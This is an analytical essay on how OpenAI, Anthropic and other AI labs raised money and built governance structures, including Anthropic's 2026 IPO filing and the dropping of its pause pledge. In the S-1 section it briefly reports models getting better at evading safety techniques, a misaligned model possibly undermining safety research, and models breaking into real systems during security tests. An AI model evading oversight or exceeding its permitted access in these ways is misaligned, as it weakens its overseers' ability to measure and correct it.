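In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. Hoffman's foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures invested first. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what donors gave OpenAI in its first six years.

OpenAI's investors all had to agree that the company's duty to its charter, which sets out its commitments on safety and shared benefit, came before their financial stake. In its operating agreement, the company advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play in a world with AGI.

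OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. When asked that May how the company would make money, Altman said he had no idea. He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system to find a way to pay them back. A cap that high matters only if larger returns are a serious possibility, so by setting it OpenAI also signalled to investors how much they might earn.

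Microsoft had more immediate reasons to invest. OpenAI would run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling the results. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train large models with Google's. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was worried about falling behind a competitor, not about human extinction. Musk had also wanted a counterweight to Google, so a company with no particular interest in AI safety could support the same lab he had.

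Donors to OpenAI received no shares. The company now values its nonprofit foundation's stake at about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what donors gave. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the foundation had about $200 billion in assets, KTVU reported. Musk, who lost the case, had sought as much as $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg.

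### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic sold shares from the beginning, but its first backers were much like OpenAI's donors. Tallinn led its $124 million first round in May 2021, and Moskovitz and former Google chairman Eric Schmidt also took part. Bankman-Fried led the $580 million second round in April 2022. About $500 million came from his companies, and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested.

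Anthropic's first two funding announcements offered little to investors who wanted a quick profit. In the first, the company described the danger mildly, saying that large AI systems could be "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque" and that it would do research to make them steerable. It expected chances to create commercial value "down the road" but named no product. The second announcement was mainly about experiments on how safety problems emerge as models grow.

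Tallinn had already explained that he invested in AI companies to displace investors who did not care about the consequences. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who said he was getting rich to give his fortune away. Both men had therefore accepted the argument that AI was dangerous before Anthropic existed, as OpenAI's safety recruits had. This may have spared the founders some early pressure to ship products. It also meant that Bankman-Fried alone supplied about 70% of the money Anthropic raised in its first two years.

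Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed seven months after the second round. Prosecutors said he had taken customers' deposits to fund his investments, including the one in Anthropic, and a jury convicted him of fraud. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic stake, then about 8% of the company, for about $1.3 billion, which went toward repaying customers. At Anthropic's current valuation, the stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, even after dilution from later share issues.

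The episode exposes a weakness in choosing investors because they share the company's concerns. Bankman-Fried's beliefs about AI were apparently genuine, but they did not show whether the money he invested was his. His fraud also fooled many professional investors, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for it.

### The 2023 pitch

By early 2023 Anthropic needed more money than sympathetic individuals could provide. According to investor documents TechCrunch obtained that April, the company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day.

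Anthropic also used the documents to tell investors what they stood to gain. It wrote that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

One month earlier, Anthropic's *Core views* had warned the public about competitive races. A lab that believes no one will be able to catch the winners of the next two years has a very strong reason to race. In the terms of Armstrong et al.'s model, this belief raises enmity, because it implies that losing to a rival would be permanent.

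The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, since someone can think that a race is dangerous and also that it is under way and will have a lasting winner. The case for entering the race more or less requires both beliefs. The documents differed in emphasis, with the public reading mostly about the danger of the race and investors reading that Anthropic could win it. The forecast was wrong in at least one respect, since OpenAI and Google are still close competitors at the end of 2026.

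Anthropic's pitch to investors worked. Spark Capital, a conventional venture firm, led the company's $450 million round in May 2023. Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and chips. The deal closely resembled Microsoft's with OpenAI.

### Safe Superintelligence

After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They tried to raise money on a plan to make a safe superintelligence the company's first product and do nothing else until then. They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

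In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, the company raised $1 billion from firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion. The following April it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, though it still had no product and had published no research that could explain the increase.

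Safe Superintelligence emphasized safety to investors in its name and in nearly everything it published. Daniel Gross's only comment to Reuters about returns was that he wanted backers who understood that the company would spend "a couple of years" on research before bringing anything to market. The promise of a superintelligence also implies returns, because a company that owned one could presumably sell almost anything.

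Sutskever's investors may have been paying for him rather than for safety, since he had helped make several of the most important advances in the field. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, also before releasing a product. She talked mainly about AI that people could customize and work with. A famous researcher from OpenAI could evidently raise billions with or without a safety narrative, though Sutskever got the higher valuation.

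### The wording of Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic itself soon raised much larger sums. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* records a $30 billion round in February 2026, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes a $65 billion round that followed.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | not announced |
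| May 2023 | $450 million | about $4 billion |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |

The table leaves out the money that Amazon, Google and other corporate partners invested separately.

The next step was an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the general public. To do this in the United States, a company must file an S-1, a document that describes its business and the risks it sees. This gave Anthropic a legal reason to discuss danger and returns in the same document. In September, Semafor's journalists wondered how the lawyers would do this in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). They called possibly ending civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the risk section themselves.

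PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that Anthropic filed for an IPO on October 26, a few weeks after Amodei had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This wording presupposes that Anthropic will build advanced AI. It does not forbid the company to stop, but a purpose of protecting humanity from AI would have left it more open whether Anthropic would build advanced AI.

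The introduction is about AI's benefits. Anthropic writes that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. It expects AI to transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did.

Anthropic mentions existential risk in the risk factors section of its SEC filing. The company writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

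In this carefully worded sentence, Anthropic reports the concern without quite endorsing it, and does not mention that its chief executive is among the people inside the organization who hold it. The sentence gives no probability, although *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The danger is also conditional on something a careful developer could presumably prevent, so the wording still implies a case for entering the field.

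Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nearby passages are more direct, which supports his point about the wording. In them, Anthropic writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them.

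Other passages are more alarming than the one about extinction because they describe the company's daily work. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does an increasing amount of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Four of its models broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic also doubts that the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

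In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, but concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Critics such as Coxon had been saying much the same about the company. The disclosure also helps protect Anthropic legally, since shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger the company described before they bought shares.

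The length of the risk section attracted a lot of attention. According to Mills, it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's 2012 filing. Much of the difference probably comes from cautious lawyers, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words about its risks, and quantum computers are not generally seen as a threat to humanity's survival.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. He traces the prospectus to the railway manias and proposes that AI companies publish a second one for the public. An S-1 exists to protect people who buy shares, so even extinction is listed as a risk to the business. His criticism therefore applies to securities law as much as to Anthropic.

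### Safety as an asset and a liability

Anthropic treats its reputation for safety as part of what it is selling. On the cover page, it describes its legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In the risk section, it lists "reputation and brand" before its finances among the things that bad events could damage. Companies often use that order, so it proves little. But Anthropic asks businesses to trust it with their data and code, which gives it more reason than most companies to worry about its reputation. According to Nolan, it also lists Amodei's personal reputation among its risks.

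The same reputation can also cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company's public positions and its executives' statements have drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and may continue to. Anthropic fears investigations, rules that officials enforce against it but not against similar rivals, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. These passages do not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei online in September.

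These fears had a basis. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

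Anthropic wrote that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. This is one of the few times it told investors in writing that it would keep doing something that might lower their returns. But it may expect its political activity to help its business in other ways, for instance by reassuring customers or by shaping the rules its rivals have to follow.

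### The listing

In September, while Coxon's resignation was still in the headlines, Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) cited several sources who said the company would probably still go public in 2026. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It had hoped to sell shares for $70 to $78, but strong demand let it price them at $83, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Anthropic may not have received all of it, because the S-1 had provided for some existing shareholders to sell too.

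ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The buyers got just over 5% of the company and very little power, because the founders hold half the ordinary votes and a trust can elect most of the board.

Investors were mainly buying growth. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the period, but this was largely an accounting effect. Mowshowitz explains that about $80 billion of losses in the first half came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. By his reckoning, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of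 cash in those six months, and it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) remarks that investors bought the shares despite the warnings, and adds that they can buy the upside but nobody can buy protection from the downside. The second point largely explains the first. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Refusing to buy Anthropic's shares would not protect her, and if everyone died, her government bonds would be worthless too. She loses nothing extra by owning the shares, and in the other 90% of cases she may do very well. A high share price is therefore compatible with almost any belief about extinction. It is better evidence about dangers that would hurt Anthropic more than other companies, such as lawsuits, regulation or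 an accident involving Claude.

### Labs that raised money without the warnings

Mistral, a French company, shows that a new lab could raise money without talking about catastrophe. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in April 2023 and raised €105 million within about two months, before they had a product. They raised another €385 million in December. Their pitch was that Europe needed its own AI company and that businesses would want open models they could run and modify themselves. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, has said that talk of AGI is "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he does not believe in AGI.

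Mistral raised €490 million in its first eight months, not far from what Anthropic raised in its first two years. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, while Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic also had stronger models and far more revenue, which could explain the whole gap without the safety narrative.

Mistral started after ChatGPT had made investors eager to own part of an AI lab, so Cohere is a better comparison for the period before that. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019 to sell language models to businesses, and it put little emphasis on existential risk. Between September 2021 and February 2022 it raised $165 million from venture firms. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds, more than four times as much, but $500 million of that came from Bankman-Fried, who was spending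 other people's money. Without his investment the total falls to $204 million, so most of the safety narrative's measurable advantage before ChatGPT came from him.

Larger companies did not need the safety narrative to raise money either. In June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure, almost exactly the amount Anthropic raised in November. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, largely to its early focus on business customers.

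Anthropic's valuation kept rising while an outside rating of its safety practices fell, which is also evidence against the idea that late investors were paying for safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades how AI developers manage risk, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because Anthropic had replaced some measurable limits in its safety policy with vaguer ones. It lowered the score to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month of the $30 billion round, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development in certain circumstances. Few investors can have studied SaferAI's grades, but presumably some would have asked about them if safety had been central to their decision.

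The safety narrative was most useful for raising money when few people would fund a lab for other reasons. OpenAI used it to win support from Musk and Open Philanthropy when it had no plan to earn revenue, and Anthropic used it to attract backers who did not demand a product in its first two years. After that, revenue could attract investors who were unfamiliar with arguments about AI risk. Safety concern may still have helped indirectly, because many of the researchers who built the profitable models had joined to work on safety. Comparing funding rounds cannot separate this effect from other influences, because Mistral and Cohere hired different people from the same small pool of researchers.

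## Legal structures and written pledges offered as proof

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had taken investors' money, the public had a new reason to doubt them, because the investors would profit if the companies hurried. The companies responded with legal structures and written pledges that they said would keep safety ahead of profit when the two conflicted.

A lab's promise to be careful is weak evidence that it will be, because a reckless lab can make the same promise just as easily. The promise is better evidence if breaking it would cost the lab more than it could gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a risky model would earn a lab $1 billion, but breaking its promise would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Even a greedy lab would keep that promise, so outsiders would not need to know its leaders' motives. But if a release a few years later would earn $20 billion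 and the penalty were still $2 billion, the promise would restrain only people who would have been careful anyway. This is a serious problem for AI labs because they expect the rewards and the dangers to grow together.

Someone also has to impose the penalty for breaking a pledge. If a lab's leaders can rewrite the pledge, or are the only judges of whether they have kept it, they risk little more than embarrassment. But people who write rules for a technology that does not exist yet will get some of them wrong, so a pledge that nobody can change might do harm.

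### The nonprofit and its board

OpenAI's first safeguard was its legal form. As a nonprofit in 2015, it had no shareholders who could press it to release something dangerous for profit. That November, Altman proposed a bylaw that would have required the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The board would have had to enforce this against the people running OpenAI, and Altman and Musk were about to become co-chairs.

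A board also can't withhold consent to a release it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, who was a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Altman's bylaw probably would not have covered ChatGPT, which posed little threat to humanity and resembled models OpenAI had already offered to developers. But in practice, executives decided which releases the board heard about.

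The nonprofit form also gave the public a representative, Delaware's attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This power had little visible effect during OpenAI's first nine years.

### The promise to stop competing

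In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter in which it said it was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

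With this promise, OpenAI directly answered the objection that a new lab makes everyone hurry. If it kept the promise, it would stop adding to the haste when haste was most dangerous.

But OpenAI would judge whether the other project shared its values and was careful enough, and how close it was to success. The founders had started OpenAI largely because they distrusted DeepMind, so DeepMind, the strongest lab at the time, might well have failed the test. The suggested trigger also works badly in a close race. If three labs each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, the race is already dangerous, but none of them meets the condition. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so it was promising to keep up with the leading labs while also promising to give way to one of them.

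OpenAI later used the promise as evidence of its good intentions. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its early 2023 strategy statement, lists the promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The promise has since become less prominent, although OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn it. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the Charter with a new statement that Altman published in April 2026 and found no mention of stepping aside for another project. In the new statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could mean a joint slowdown, which might do more good than one lab giving way to another. But Altman does not say what would trigger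 such a period, and he does not commit OpenAI to stop.

He also promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but does not explain why this one is missing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company's agreements with two states refer to it, so a regulator could argue that the promise still stands.

### The capped-profit company

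The Charter gained some legal force in March 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company. OpenAI (2019) said it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise billions of dollars while serving its mission. Investors and employees had to sign paperwork that opened with a large purple box putting the Charter ahead of investors' returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

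OpenAI said that capping returns would send any profit above the cap to the nonprofit and reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited wealth. The second reason makes sense in principle, but the first investors' cap was very high, at 100 times their investment, and below it they had the same incentives as investors without a cap. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

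OpenAI also kept some freedom to change the arrangement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The investors had the strongest reason to want the cap removed, and OpenAI would have to keep raising money from investors.

### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no vote.

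After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal and then changed his mind. Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that commercial interests had defeated the mechanism for holding OpenAI to its Charter.

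In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Six years later, OpenAI's staff used that power against the board by threatening to quit. The directors had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but they could not make researchers stay, and OpenAI could not do without Microsoft's computers. The directors could have let OpenAI collapse, and Toner reportedly told its executives that this might be consistent with the mission. But humanity would have gained little if nearly all the staff had continued the same work at Microsoft.

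OpenAI's firing and rehiring of Sam Altman in November 2023 doesn't clearly show that safety lost to profit. The board gave staff few details, and its stated complaint was about Altman's candor. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Many employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return because they expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of $86 billion. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had been able to point to a dangerous model and had explained its decision clearly.

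### The 2025 conversion

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis set off OpenAI's restructuring effort. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, it agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

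Some investors, however, had pushed OpenAI to end its nonprofit's control. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that OpenAI had given its latest investors the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it did not do so by certain deadlines. A safety commitment is most convincing when a company would lose a lot by breaking it. If these reports are right, OpenAI had signed contracts under which it could have to repay billions for keeping its commitment.

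The conversion took effect on October 28, 2025, and changed the 2019 arrangement as follows:

| Question | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control? | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| How much can investors earn? | Up to 100 times their money in the first round | No limit |
| What does the nonprofit receive? | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, and more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
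| What comes first? | The Charter | The mission alone on safety and security, and a balance of interests elsewhere |

Altman justified ending the profit cap by saying it had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate. A company with strong competitors is less likely to capture most of the value that AI creates and has to offer investors terms as good as its rivals'.

Whether the new terms leave the nonprofit with less money depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, but its 26% stake would now bring it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares were worth. If OpenAI produced only $500 billion, the nonprofit might have received nothing under the old terms and would now receive $130 billion.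 The new terms are therefore safer for the nonprofit but give up much of the gain if OpenAI earns an extreme amount, which OpenAI said in 2019 it expected to do if it succeeded.

OpenAI also removed the cap at about the time it might have begun to limit investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's share at 26%, so its $130 billion stake implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. At that value, ignoring dilution, an investment made when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion would have grown more than 100-fold.

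The new terms are in some ways stricter about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the directors' duty and the committee's power "silver linings".

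California can also enforce the memorandum. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can cancel the memorandum alone.

The right to receive notice does not include a right to veto, and the board of the nonprofit can give up the special shares that secure the nonprofit's control. A judge can easily check whether OpenAI sent a letter 21 days in advance, but it would be much harder to prove that directors who approved a profitable release had considered anything besides the mission.

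The directors also largely oversee themselves. At the conversion, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also due to sit on the company's board, and one more director was to leave the company's board within a year. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Its best-known attempt, the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, was reversed after five days.

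OpenAI drew more attention for changing its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that in 2024 the nonprofit cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also notes the loss of the word "safely". The directors' new legal duty probably matters more than that one word, though it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by removing the word.

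### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a court to undo the conversion. He had sued in 2024, arguing that his early communications with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, under which assets may be used only for a charitable purpose. He said they had broken the trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business.

Elon Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Other reports put the sum at anything from $134 billion to more than $180 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their positions.

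On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year legal deadline to sue. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that the jurors found he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he was suing over.

The jury was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". She also dismissed Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

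Musk was right that the jury had not ruled on his main accusations. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered questions only about timing. They did not decide whether the founders had created a charitable trust, whether the restructuring broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to depend on a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

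They also think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. OpenAI changed in steps over a decade, so a donor who sued after the first step would have had little to complain about, but waiting to see where the steps led might have meant missing the deadline to sue. Musk was also an awkward defender of the nonprofit, since he owned a competing lab and had tried to turn OpenAI into a company under his own control.

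### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's structure and chose a different one. They made their company a public benefit corporation but did not think this was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, explains that this form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

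The company argued for doing more on economic grounds. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. If AI could cause harms as large as "fundamental threats to humanity", ordinary corporate governance would give them too little weight.

Anthropic created a special class of shares for a trust with five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic promised them this majority within four years. The trustees could, for example, make sure that Anthropic's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks before releasing them, but the company did not expect them to interfere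 in everyday business.

The trustees have less direct control than OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2023, because they choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive but can't do it themselves. They would face the same difficulty those directors did if the staff took the chief executive's side.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Allowing such changes is a reasonable precaution with an untested design, but the announcement gave no percentages, so a reader could not tell how secure the trust was.

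Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who then elected their own successors. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and three people who ran charities, including two with close ties to effective altruism. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from that group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty.

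Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke probably knows more than most alignment researchers about running an institution in a crisis, but he would presumably have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Votes after the listing

When Anthropic went public, it added a second center of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel" and sets out five classes of shares:

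| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
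| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

Class F consists of a single share. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and the founders keep its votes even as they give away their wealth, with each having pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. The share disappears once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

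The arrangement protects Anthropic well against impatient shareholders. A hedge fund that wanted the company to skip a safety test could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote. Amazon and Google have invested billions but have almost no votes.

The arrangement is a weaker check on the founders. According to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. That support may not be hard to get, since more than 90% of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board in 2023. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had refused to let Musk have a majority without firm limits. Anthropic's seven founders share their majority and leave most board seats to the trust, so none of them has the control Musk asked for, though the public still has to trust them as a group.

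### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its most specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a lab's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's central clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not comply with the necessary safety procedures in time.

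Outsiders could compare a model's test results with the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and ask whether the safeguards were ready. But the policy was not a contract, and Anthropic could amend it, as it did in 2024 when it loosened some of the limits.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the requirement to pause in version 3.0, which it announced on February 24, 2026. The announcement called the policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

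Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", with the least careful developers setting the pace. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

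The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic revised it four more times by July, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over the outside review.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with the pledge's purpose. Anthropic gave competitors' progress as a reason, but a pledge to pause matters when competitors keep going, since a lab gives up little by pausing if every other lab does too. The company already knew about this problem when it made the pledge, having warned of competitive races six months earlier in *Core views*.

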